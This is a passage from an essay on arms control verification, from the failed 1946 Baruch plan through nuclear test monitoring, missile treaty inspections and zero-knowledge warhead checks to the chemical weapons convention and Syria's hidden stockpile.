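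The United States never gave a date for destroying its bombs. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm, and the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini the same month. The Soviet Union admitted that nobody could guarantee an agreement on control once the ban was in place.

*The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, describes what followed as a debate in name only. On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch then resigned. The commission declared an impasse in May 1948, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving its reports. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

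### Trust, the American monopoly and the order of steps

Mistrust alone does not seem to explain why the plan failed, although there was plenty of suspicion in 1946. Better checks solve the problem of mistrust in the first game of the previous section, but checks were one of the things the Soviet Union objected to most.

The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe explains this better. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought Soviet secrecy served mainly to hide the country's weakness after the war. Geologists and inspectors free to travel anywhere would have reassured Washington, but they would also have made the Soviet Union less safe by exposing that weakness while only the United States had atomic bombs.

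It is also uncertain whether either government preferred mutual restraint to a race. Soviet scientists had resumed nuclear research in 1944, and Wu cautioned that the reasons for Soviet policy were still not known with certainty in 1972. Bechhoefer observed that the United States had demobilised so far by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the country "naked".

Even if both countries did want restraint, the American monopoly made the offer lopsided. Suppose that each year in which only the United States has the bomb is worth 0 to the Soviet Union, each year in which both have it is worth 2, and each year under completed international control is worth 4. Suppose also that Moscow gives each year nine-tenths of the weight of the year before. If it refuses the plan and needs three years to build a bomb, refusal is worth 14.6 in total. If it accepts and the United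 States keeps its monopoly during a ten-year transition, acceptance is worth 13.9. In this example, Moscow does better by refusing even if it is certain that Washington will keep its word.

A shorter transition would change the answer. If it took five years, and a broken American promise permanently left the Soviet Union with a payoff of 0, accepting the plan would be better once Soviet leaders were about 62 percent confident that the United States would keep its promise.

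The time the Soviet Union needed to build its own bomb matters just as much. Bush and another adviser, James Conant, had estimated three to four years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought 20 years was much more likely. If Groves had been right, Moscow would have been better off accepting even the ten-year transition with only about 17 percent confidence. An American official who believed Groves could reasonably think there was time to insist on American terms. Wu suspects that such mistaken estimates encouraged the United States to hold firm.

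The American monopoly also made the order of steps harder to settle. Rivals who distrust each other can often cooperate by each giving up a little at a time, because a state that risks less at each stage needs less confidence in the other. The United States could have handed over plants and bombs in instalments, but a government cannot take back what surveyors have learned about its territory. The consultants made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, which would have required the Soviet Union to make an irreversible concession when it was weakest.

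Of the three explanations, the order of steps is the most convincing. No order looks safe for both sides, mainly because only the United States had the bomb. A published timetable might have helped. Bush had wanted the stages to be clear enough to make the plan acceptable, and Wu found that American planners gave little thought to what the Soviet Union would need. But the Soviet Union also rejected international ownership as interference in its internal affairs, and a better timetable would not have changed that.

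### Inspection without international ownership

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has tested the consultants' claim that inspection could not work while states kept their own nuclear industries. Under the treaty, nearly all the states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on nuclear plants that they or their companies own. No Authority controls the world's uranium.

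The consultants were clearly wrong about some things. They had predicted that rivalry would undermine such a system from the outset, but governments with large nuclear industries, such as Germany and Japan, came to tolerate foreign inspectors. The IAEA also managed to recruit inspectors. Wu noted in 1972 that they were professionals in safeguarding nuclear material, and that they dealt more with the processing and use of fuel than with mines. The consultants had instead wanted researchers who also did inspections, and a system that started at the mine.

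But the consultants were trying to solve the harder problem of protecting countries in a world where nobody had the bomb and one successful cheat might be decisive. The treaty let five states keep their weapons, and many of the states that accept inspection also rely on an American promise to defend them. A missed violation is less disastrous for them, so they can accept less certainty. No group of great powers has ever given up all its bombs and relied on inspection to stop the others from cheating.

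States also choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built bombs, while many of the states that joined probably had little interest in building one. The members' good record of compliance shows that inspectors can reassure neighbours, but it is weaker evidence that they can stop a determined rival from building a bomb.

The consultants' point about shared steps still holds. A state can lawfully own a plant that enriches uranium for power stations and could also enrich it for bombs. Such plants have also become easier to hide. The separation plants of 1946 were enormous, but the consultants warned that their size was "not a law of nature", and modern centrifuge plants are far smaller and use much less electricity. International ownership would have made any national enrichment plant a violation in itself, whereas today's inspectors often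 have to judge what a lawful plant is for.

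## Nuclear tests and missiles: what two rivals could check for themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to put atomic energy under international ownership, but from 1963 onwards they agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. They negotiated the main missile agreements between themselves and checked them with their own satellites, and later their own inspectors, without any global institution. This is the strongest evidence against the argument for global institutions, because the two countries were enemies and each had enough weapons to destroy the other.

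### How many inspections would expose a secret test

A nuclear test in the open air is hard to hide because it makes a bright flash and scatters radioactive dust across borders. American aircraft found such dust within days of the first Soviet test in 1949. An underground test may leave only a tremor, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell it from a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

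The two governments argued for years over how many inspections to allow. In August 1960, according to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes a December 1962 letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again accepted inspections in principle. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three. The US Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that President Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

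Even the small gap between three and seven visits could have mattered. Suppose that 50 tremors in the Soviet Union looked suspicious each year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. Three visits would have had a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, seven visits 55 percent, and 20 visits 93 percent. (The counts of tremors and tests are invented, and real inspectors would have started with the most suspicious tremors.) But every extra visit would also have given inspectors another chance to spy, so the trade-off between transparency and security applied here too.

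The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. In July 1963 the negotiators took only 12 days to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty covered only what each country could see from outside. It greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race, as both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, though only underground.

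In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding this limit, partly because of a mistake about geology. The ground under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of a blast's shock waves than the ground under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so analysts who relied on measurements from Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. The two rivals found and corrected this error without outside help. In 1988 each let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there, and both ratified the agreement in 1990.

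### What a worldwide network adds

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It has not entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China, have not done so. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs the treaty's monitoring network, which will have 337 facilities when complete: 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories. In February 2026, 307 of these facilities were certified and operating, according to the CTBTO (2026).

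The United States has a powerful monitoring system of its own, but signals weaken with distance, and few countries would let a rival's military install seismometers near their test sites. Russia and China do, however, host stations for the international network. The network's plan places at least three main seismic stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres, of any point on the continents (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Many stations are groups of sensors. A tremor reaches every sensor in a group, while much of the background noise differs between sensors, so adding the recordings together makes the tremor stand out. In theory, a station with 16 sensors can detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single sensor could detect.

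The CTBTO says the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was weaker than 1,000 tonnes, and engineers were still building the network, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon, a gas produced by nuclear explosions but not chemical ones. The gas doesn't always escape in time to be useful. Stations found none after the 2009 test, and none until 55 days after the 2013 test.

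North Korea announced each of these tests and several countries recorded the tremors themselves, so nobody needed the network to learn of them. But the network gave every member government the same data, including governments that lacked good instruments and those that would not have trusted Washington's account. The five steps of the argument leave out the credibility that comes from sharing data this way, which matters much more when the accused state denies the accusation.

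### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also accused China of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and of muffling its explosions in underground cavities. China called the claim groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing.

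The head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from the Japanese research institute JIIA. Eleven days later, a second American official gave a time and a magnitude of 2.75. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had recorded the tremor and there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

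Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. He gave locations about 60 kilometres apart. He said both were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone. His two statements are compatible, because recording a tremor is much easier than identifying it as a nuclear test.

Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR, an organisation that watches for nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. An explosion pushes the ground outward in all directions, which makes strong compressional waves, while an earthquake slides rock sideways and usually makes stronger shear waves. The signal had the pattern of an explosion, but small earthquakes can produce that pattern too, and only one good station had recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis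 of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, found that satellite photographs did not settle the question either.

Kitov did not know the exact time of the alleged test. He reprocessed the network's data from the three days around it by comparing each recording with the waveforms of earlier tremors in the same area. The network's published catalogue for that area is complete only down to about magnitude 4, and it lists one event for 22 June, which he considers too strong to be the alleged test. His method found 30 events over the three days, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most happened during the working day in places with known seismic or industrial activity, which suggests mining. He did not single out any as a likely test, and a human analyst would still need to review them all.

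Muffling would make the task harder. In hard rock like that at the Chinese site, a large cavity can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies that Liang cites. A 400-tonne test would then resemble one of 10 to 20 tonnes, far below what the network can reliably identify worldwide. The network can do better at known test sites, where it can compare signals with recordings of past explosions. A cavity may also leak radioactive gas, and a state that digs one cannot know in advance how well it will work. Even so, the network could miss tests of some military importance. The National Academies thought that tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help a country improve its weapon designs, while smaller ones would be useful mostly for safety and for simple low-yield weapons.

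The test-ban treaty lets inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event, but only after it enters into force. The United States and China have therefore both helped to block the procedure that might have settled their dispute. They could instead agree to visit each other's test sites, as Washington and Moscow did in 1988. American scientists are still working on better sensors, and in September 2026 they set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, as reported in The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

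The global network did not establish what happened in this case, but without it and NORSAR, other governments would have had to choose between believing an accuser that wanted to resume testing and a defendant that wanted to be cleared. NORSAR belongs to one small country, though, which suggests that an independent national laboratory with access to shared data can provide some of the needed credibility.

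### Counting missiles from orbit

Satellites made the first agreements on missiles possible. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes many months to build, and missile submarines are built in a few large shipyards. By the late 1960s both countries could photograph the silos and submarines from space and count them.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. One restricted defences against missiles, and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The second agreement did not give the number of land-based launchers on each side. The United States had 1,054 and relied on its own estimate of about 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The agreement capped modern missile submarines at 44 for the United States and 62 for the Soviet Union.

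Both agreements said that each side would check compliance by national technical means, such as its own spy satellites and sensors. Although both states guarded their secrets closely, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them. They also set up a joint commission where officials could raise suspicions in private.

The system caught at least one serious violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The agreement on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outwards, and this one was deep inside the Soviet Union. The United States had found the evidence by itself, but Moscow claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It took a change in Soviet politics before Moscow admitted the violation in 1989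 and dismantled the radar.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Because the 1972 agreement limited launchers, both countries put more warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. A second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, tried to address this with a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. Each side could watch the other's flight tests by radar, so the rule needed no inspectors, but it could only show how many warheads a missile was able to carry. The US Senate never approved the treaty.

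### Letting inspectors in

Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a truck-launched missile that could reach western Europe. A truck can hide in a forest or a shed, so if satellite images show 50 trucks on Monday and 50 on Thursday, analysts cannot tell whether they are the same 50.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This made checking easier because any such missile was now a violation, much like the danger signals of the 1946 plan. The two countries still had to confirm that the missiles were gone and that factories had stopped making them, so each sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 between them, and to visit bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived outside the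 gates of a factory at Votkinsk in Russia. They could X-ray large containers leaving the factory because it made a lawful long-range missile whose lower stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 went further and limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, counted as carrying no more than 6,000 warheads in total. Inspectors could now look at the front end of a missile to check how many warheads it carried. The two sides still did much of their checking by satellite. On request, a country had to bring its mobile launchers into the open and pull back the roofs of their garages so that the other side could photograph them from space.

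Soviet leaders had rejected such visits for decades but accepted them when Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the country. This fits Coe and Vaynman's view that inspections are less threatening to a more open society. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and now has an estimated 12,241, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). The end of the Cold War probably did more than the treaties to reduce the number, but the treaties let each side see that the other was cutting too.

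The INF Treaty also shows the weakness of an agreement with no outside judge. Its inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, nobody had a right to inspect, and no third party could rule on the evidence. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### New START and its end

The last of these agreements, New START, dates from 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in active service. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

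Ten of the 18 inspections were for bases with deployed weapons. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose a missile to check. The host then opened it and showed them the warheads under covers that hid their shape, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without learning much else.

This kind of spot check works best against large-scale cheating. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors check ten random missiles a year, they have about a 65 percent chance of finding an overloaded one in the first year and about a 96 percent chance within three years. If the country overloads only four missiles, the chance in the first year is about 10 percent. Both governments could accept this, because a few extra warheads would not have changed the balance between them.

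The United States and Russia held 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, using almost all of their combined quota of 36 a year. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, Russia justified the suspension by saying the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it. Russia did not claim that the inspections had failed as a way of counting weapons.

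From then on each side had to rely on its own intelligence. In January 2025 the US State Department told Congress that Russia had probably not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Satellites and spies can apparently detect a rapid build-up, but not a few extra warheads.

New START expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep observing its limits, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Kontrola zbrojeń po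 New START*, from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, reports that Putin again offered to respect the old limits while negotiators worked on new ones, and that Trump declined. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

The two countries still warn each other before certain missile launches, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China could join a similar arrangement. It also raises the idea of a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for all three countries. China is unlikely to exceed that limit anyway, but nobody would have a formal way to verify compliance.

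A global inspectorate would probably not have saved New START. Russia stopped the inspections because of its conflict with the West over Ukraine, and it could have turned away international inspectors for the same reason. Turning them away might have offended more countries, but Russia was already willing to offend many.

### Proving that a warhead is real

None of these treaties required anyone to dismantle a warhead under inspection. Even the INF Treaty let each side remove and keep the nuclear part of a missile before destroying the rest. Deeper cuts would need a way to confirm that the warheads themselves were gone.

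Suppose a country brings a sealed container to a dismantling plant and declares that it holds a warhead. The container might hold a dummy, while the real warhead is in a warehouse. Inspectors could easily tell the difference with a detailed X-ray, but that would also show them how the weapon works. No nuclear state wants a rival to learn this, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others build weapons, so they could not show the design to inspectors from non-nuclear states either.

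One solution is to use a machine that measures the radiation from the container but doesn't display the measurements. It shows only a green light if it finds, say, more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices together from 1996 to 2002, but never used them in real inspections. Each side may distrust a machine built by the other. The inspectors may suspect a hidden switch that turns the light green, and the host may suspect that the machine secretly stores the measurements.

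In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method in which the secret measurement never exists in readable form. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works roughly like this:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is genuine, for instance by picking a missile at random on an active base.
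2. The host places the reference warhead, hidden from view, between a source of neutrons and a set of detectors. Neutrons pass easily through some parts of the warhead and less easily through others, so the pattern on the detectors would normally be a picture of the inside.
3. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.
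4. The host prepares a second set of detectors in the same way for the warhead that is due to be dismantled.
5. The inspectors decide at random which set goes with which object.
6. After the measurement they read the totals. If both sets are flat, the objects match, and the inspectors have seen only a flat pattern that they could have predicted.

Imagine that every detector should end at 1,000. Behind a dense part of the warhead, where the host expects 200 neutrons to get through, it loads 800. Behind a thinner part, where it expects 700, it loads 300. A genuine warhead brings both to about 1,000, give or take 32 or so from chance. A dummy that let 350 neutrons through at the dense part would produce 1,150 there, which is far too much to blame on chance. (The host has to add the right amount of randomness to the starting counts as well, or the size of the fluctuations could give something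 away.)

The random choice stops the host from cheating with the starting counts. To pass off a dummy, the host would have to load one set of detectors to suit the reference warhead and the other to suit the dummy. The inspectors would have an even chance of swapping the two sets, which would make both patterns come out wrong. A cheating host would pass one round half the time, but ten rounds only about once in a thousand attempts.

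Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. In 2016 Goldston, Glaser and other colleagues built a working version and used it to compare arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. It could tell whether two arrangements matched without revealing them. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has tested a related method that also identifies the kinds of atoms in an object, and used it to tell mock warheads containing uranium from fakes. These results are encouraging, but testing steel cubes in a laboratory is very different from inspecting a real warhead in a military plant. A small positioning error could also make a genuine warhead fail the test, and the resulting uneven pattern would leak some of the information the method is supposed to protect.

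A more basic limit is that the method only shows that two objects match, so the result is useful only if the first one is a real warhead. It also cannot detect warheads that the host never declared. Still, inspectors from any country could be acceptable, because they would learn nothing about the design. Two rivals could use the method without a global body, but it might be even more useful to a global body, whose staff would come from many countries that have no nuclear weapons.

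### Twenty hidden warheads

Ford's example of sixteen secret warheads showed that hidden weapons matter more as arsenals shrink. Suppose two states agree on a limit and one hides 20 extra warheads, each of which could destroy two of the other side's in a surprise attack. The hidden warheads could then destroy 40 in total, which is a larger share of a small arsenal than of a large one.

| Agreed limit for each side | The hidden 20 as a share of the limit | What the other side has left after the attack |
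|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 1.3 percent | 1,510 |
| 300 | 6.7 percent | 260 |
| 100 | 20 percent | 60 |
| 0 | No limit to compare with | Nothing |

Under New START's limit, a cheater gains almost nothing, because its rival could retaliate with 1,510 warheads, more than enough to destroy it. An attack would still be suicidal if the limit were 100. If the limit were zero, the cheater could threaten 20 cities, and nobody could threaten it with nuclear weapons in return.

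In the first game from the earlier section, a state needed to be about 96 percent confident that its rival would hold back if being cheated was disastrous, as it might be in a world without nuclear weapons. If 20 warheads above a limit of 1,550 barely matter, being cheated might score 1.9, almost as much as the 2 from a race, and a state would hold back at only 9 percent confidence. Inspections good enough for New START could therefore be inadequate for abolition.

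A limit of zero warheads would be less risky than the table suggests, for two reasons. Any warhead discovered would prove cheating, and a state that had given up its weapons would still know how to make them. If it could build new ones in six months, the cheater's advantage would last for six months. But a world of states ready to rebuild would also be dangerous, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009, because in a crisis each would be tempted to start rebuilding before the others did.

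As American and Russian arsenals shrink, arms control also has to include more countries. China has about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia, according to US Council on Foreign Relations figures cited by Portal Obronny. The United States and Russia could sign New START without China because its arsenal was so small. If they cut their stockpiles to 300 each, China would have twice as many warheads as either. China would then have to join, and it would have to consider India's arsenal, as India would Pakistan's.

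If all nine nuclear-armed states checked each other in pairs, they would need 36 separate arrangements. With a shared inspectorate they would need only nine, and Pakistan would not have to admit Indian officers. This is a better argument for a global body than anything in the history of the missile treaties, although the nine states could run the inspectorate without the rest of the world. Neither a global body nor a group of nine would remove China's main objection. China relies on secrecy to ensure that its small force survives a first strike, and it fears that openness would give an enemy a list of targets. International inspectors could promise not to share what they saw, but China's ability to retaliate would then depend on their keeping that promise.

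## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors, one without

No nuclear power has let international inspectors count its warheads, but 193 states have accepted inspectors for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of these weapons. A permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that members comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans weapons made from germs and toxins. Almost as many states have joined it, but it has no inspectors. A few United Nations staff in Geneva organise its meetings and collect annual reports, which many members never send.

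Comparing the two bans should help show what a global inspectorate achieves, but a worse record for the biological ban would not by itself prove that inspectors matter, because germs are also harder to police than gases.

### Declarations, routine visits and challenges

A state that joins the chemical convention must declare any chemical weapons it holds and any factories that made them, then destroy both while inspectors watch. It must also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals on the convention's three lists. The listed chemicals range from nerve agents, which have almost no peaceful use, to substances that industry uses in huge quantities. Inspectors visit a selection of the plants each year and compare what they see with what the government declared. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April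 1997 and June 2014. By then it had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that members had declared.

Routine visits cannot find a plant that a government has kept off its list, so the convention also provides for *challenge inspections*. Any member can name a place on another member's territory and demand that the OPCW inspect it, and the accused state has no right to refuse. A 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and can take up to 108 more hours to let them into the site. It may also cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

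This is a strong right, but no member has ever used it. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting an inspection. Members are probably reluctant because an inspection that finds nothing is politically damaging. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a warehouse holds banned weapons, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it is right, because the host has had five days to remove the evidence. There is then a 60 percent chance that the inspectors find nothing. If that happened, the government would still be 67 percent sure, but the accused state would tell everyone that the inspectors had cleared it.

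Members can take milder steps first. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a worried government ask the council to clarify a situation. If the government doesn't get an answer that satisfies it within 60 days, it can request a special session of all members. But a government has to ask, because OPCW staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded governments.

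### The declared stockpiles

Inspectors have done best with weapons that governments were willing to give up. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that its members had irreversibly destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The work took far longer than planned. The United States originally had until 2007 but needed extensions until 2023.

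The United States and the Soviet Union held well over nine-tenths of chemical weapons, so they might have managed without a global body. In 1990 they agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each and inspect each other, but the agreement never took effect. In 1992 India and Pakistan promised each other never to develop, produce or use chemical weapons, but they did not agree to inspections. Five years later India joined the global convention and declared about 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. A worldwide treaty with inspectors apparently led India to disclose weapons it had kept secret under its agreement with Pakistan.

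The 2023 announcement covered only declared stockpiles, though. AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) lists four countries that were still outside the convention (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) and four members suspected of hiding stocks (Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria). It also notes that Russia had finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017. Less than a year later, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had designed, against a former Russian spy in England. OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity, but Britain had to name the culprit itself, and Russia denied the charge. In July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on two laboratories and seven Russian scientists over Novichok and the poisoning of the opposition activist Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*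 (2026).

Another gap concerns tear gas, which the convention allows police to use but forbids armies to use as a method of warfare. Members do not have to accept regular inspections of their tear gas, so nobody can verify that they keep it for the police. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) reports that after each of three visits to Ukraine during the war, two independent laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the front line. Ukraine had asked only for help in identifying the chemical, so the visits did not establish who had used it.

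### Syria before and after Assad

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would join and give up its chemical weapons. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined to ward off those strikes, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

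Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried them out of the country in 2014, in the middle of a civil war. Several countries helped destroy them, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Bombing would hardly have achieved as much, and might have released the chemicals. But the inspectors could not have done this work without the threat of bombing, so disarming Syria required both a coalition's threat of force and a global body's staff.

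But Syria had not declared everything. By May 2026 OPCW staff had raised 26 issues with its declaration and resolved only seven, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026). Chemical attacks also continued. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify who was responsible. It blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for others. In October and November 2017 Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed three resolutions to extend the inquiry, and the inquiry shut down.

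No member of the OPCW has a veto, so its members were able to bypass the UN Security Council. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its new team reported in 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never formally accused a member of using chemical weapons until then. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote.

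That was a very light punishment for gassing civilians. The OPCW's members had made it possible to assign blame without facing the veto that Baruch objected to in 1946, but sanctions binding on every country still needed the Security Council's approval. The United States fired missiles at Syria after the 2017 attack, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018 after an attack at Douma, but the Syrian government still kept undeclared weapons.

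*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of bombing Syria. The request would have been a good use of a neglected right, but I doubt inspectors would have found much.

A special 2013 decision under the Chemical Weapons Convention let inspectors visit any site in Syria that another member had linked to the country's chemical weapons programme, but the government still hid weapons from them.

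Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. In May 2026 its teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026), the Syrian authorities reported 54 aerial bombs, 25 surface-to-surface munitions and materials for making sarin, and had detained 18 people. Some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta in 2013.

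Syria declared the finds in June, and in July the OPCW's council restored its rights. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty bombs, according to the American statement in the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. This was the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified since 2014. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that a team found more suspicious equipment in early November.

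The OPCW's inspectors knew for a decade that the Assad government's declaration was false, and they kept saying so while Russia accused them of acting for political reasons. The discoveries of 2026 proved them right. But the inspectors did not find the hidden weapons until after that government had fallen, so the OPCW is only half right to say that the government tried "continuously but unsuccessfully" to mislead it.

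Even with a cooperative host, the search may never be complete. By May 2026 the inspectors had visited only a little over 20 sites, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW as doubting that his country will ever manage "a 100-percent accurate declaration". He partly blamed Israeli air strikes on suspected chemical weapons sites, carried out after Assad's fall to keep the weapons away from extremists. A state acting alone can destroy a building, but doing so makes it harder for anyone to establish what was inside.

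### The Soviet programme

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which seemed to have little military value for a country with nuclear ones, and the United States destroyed its stock. That decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation, including one into itself.

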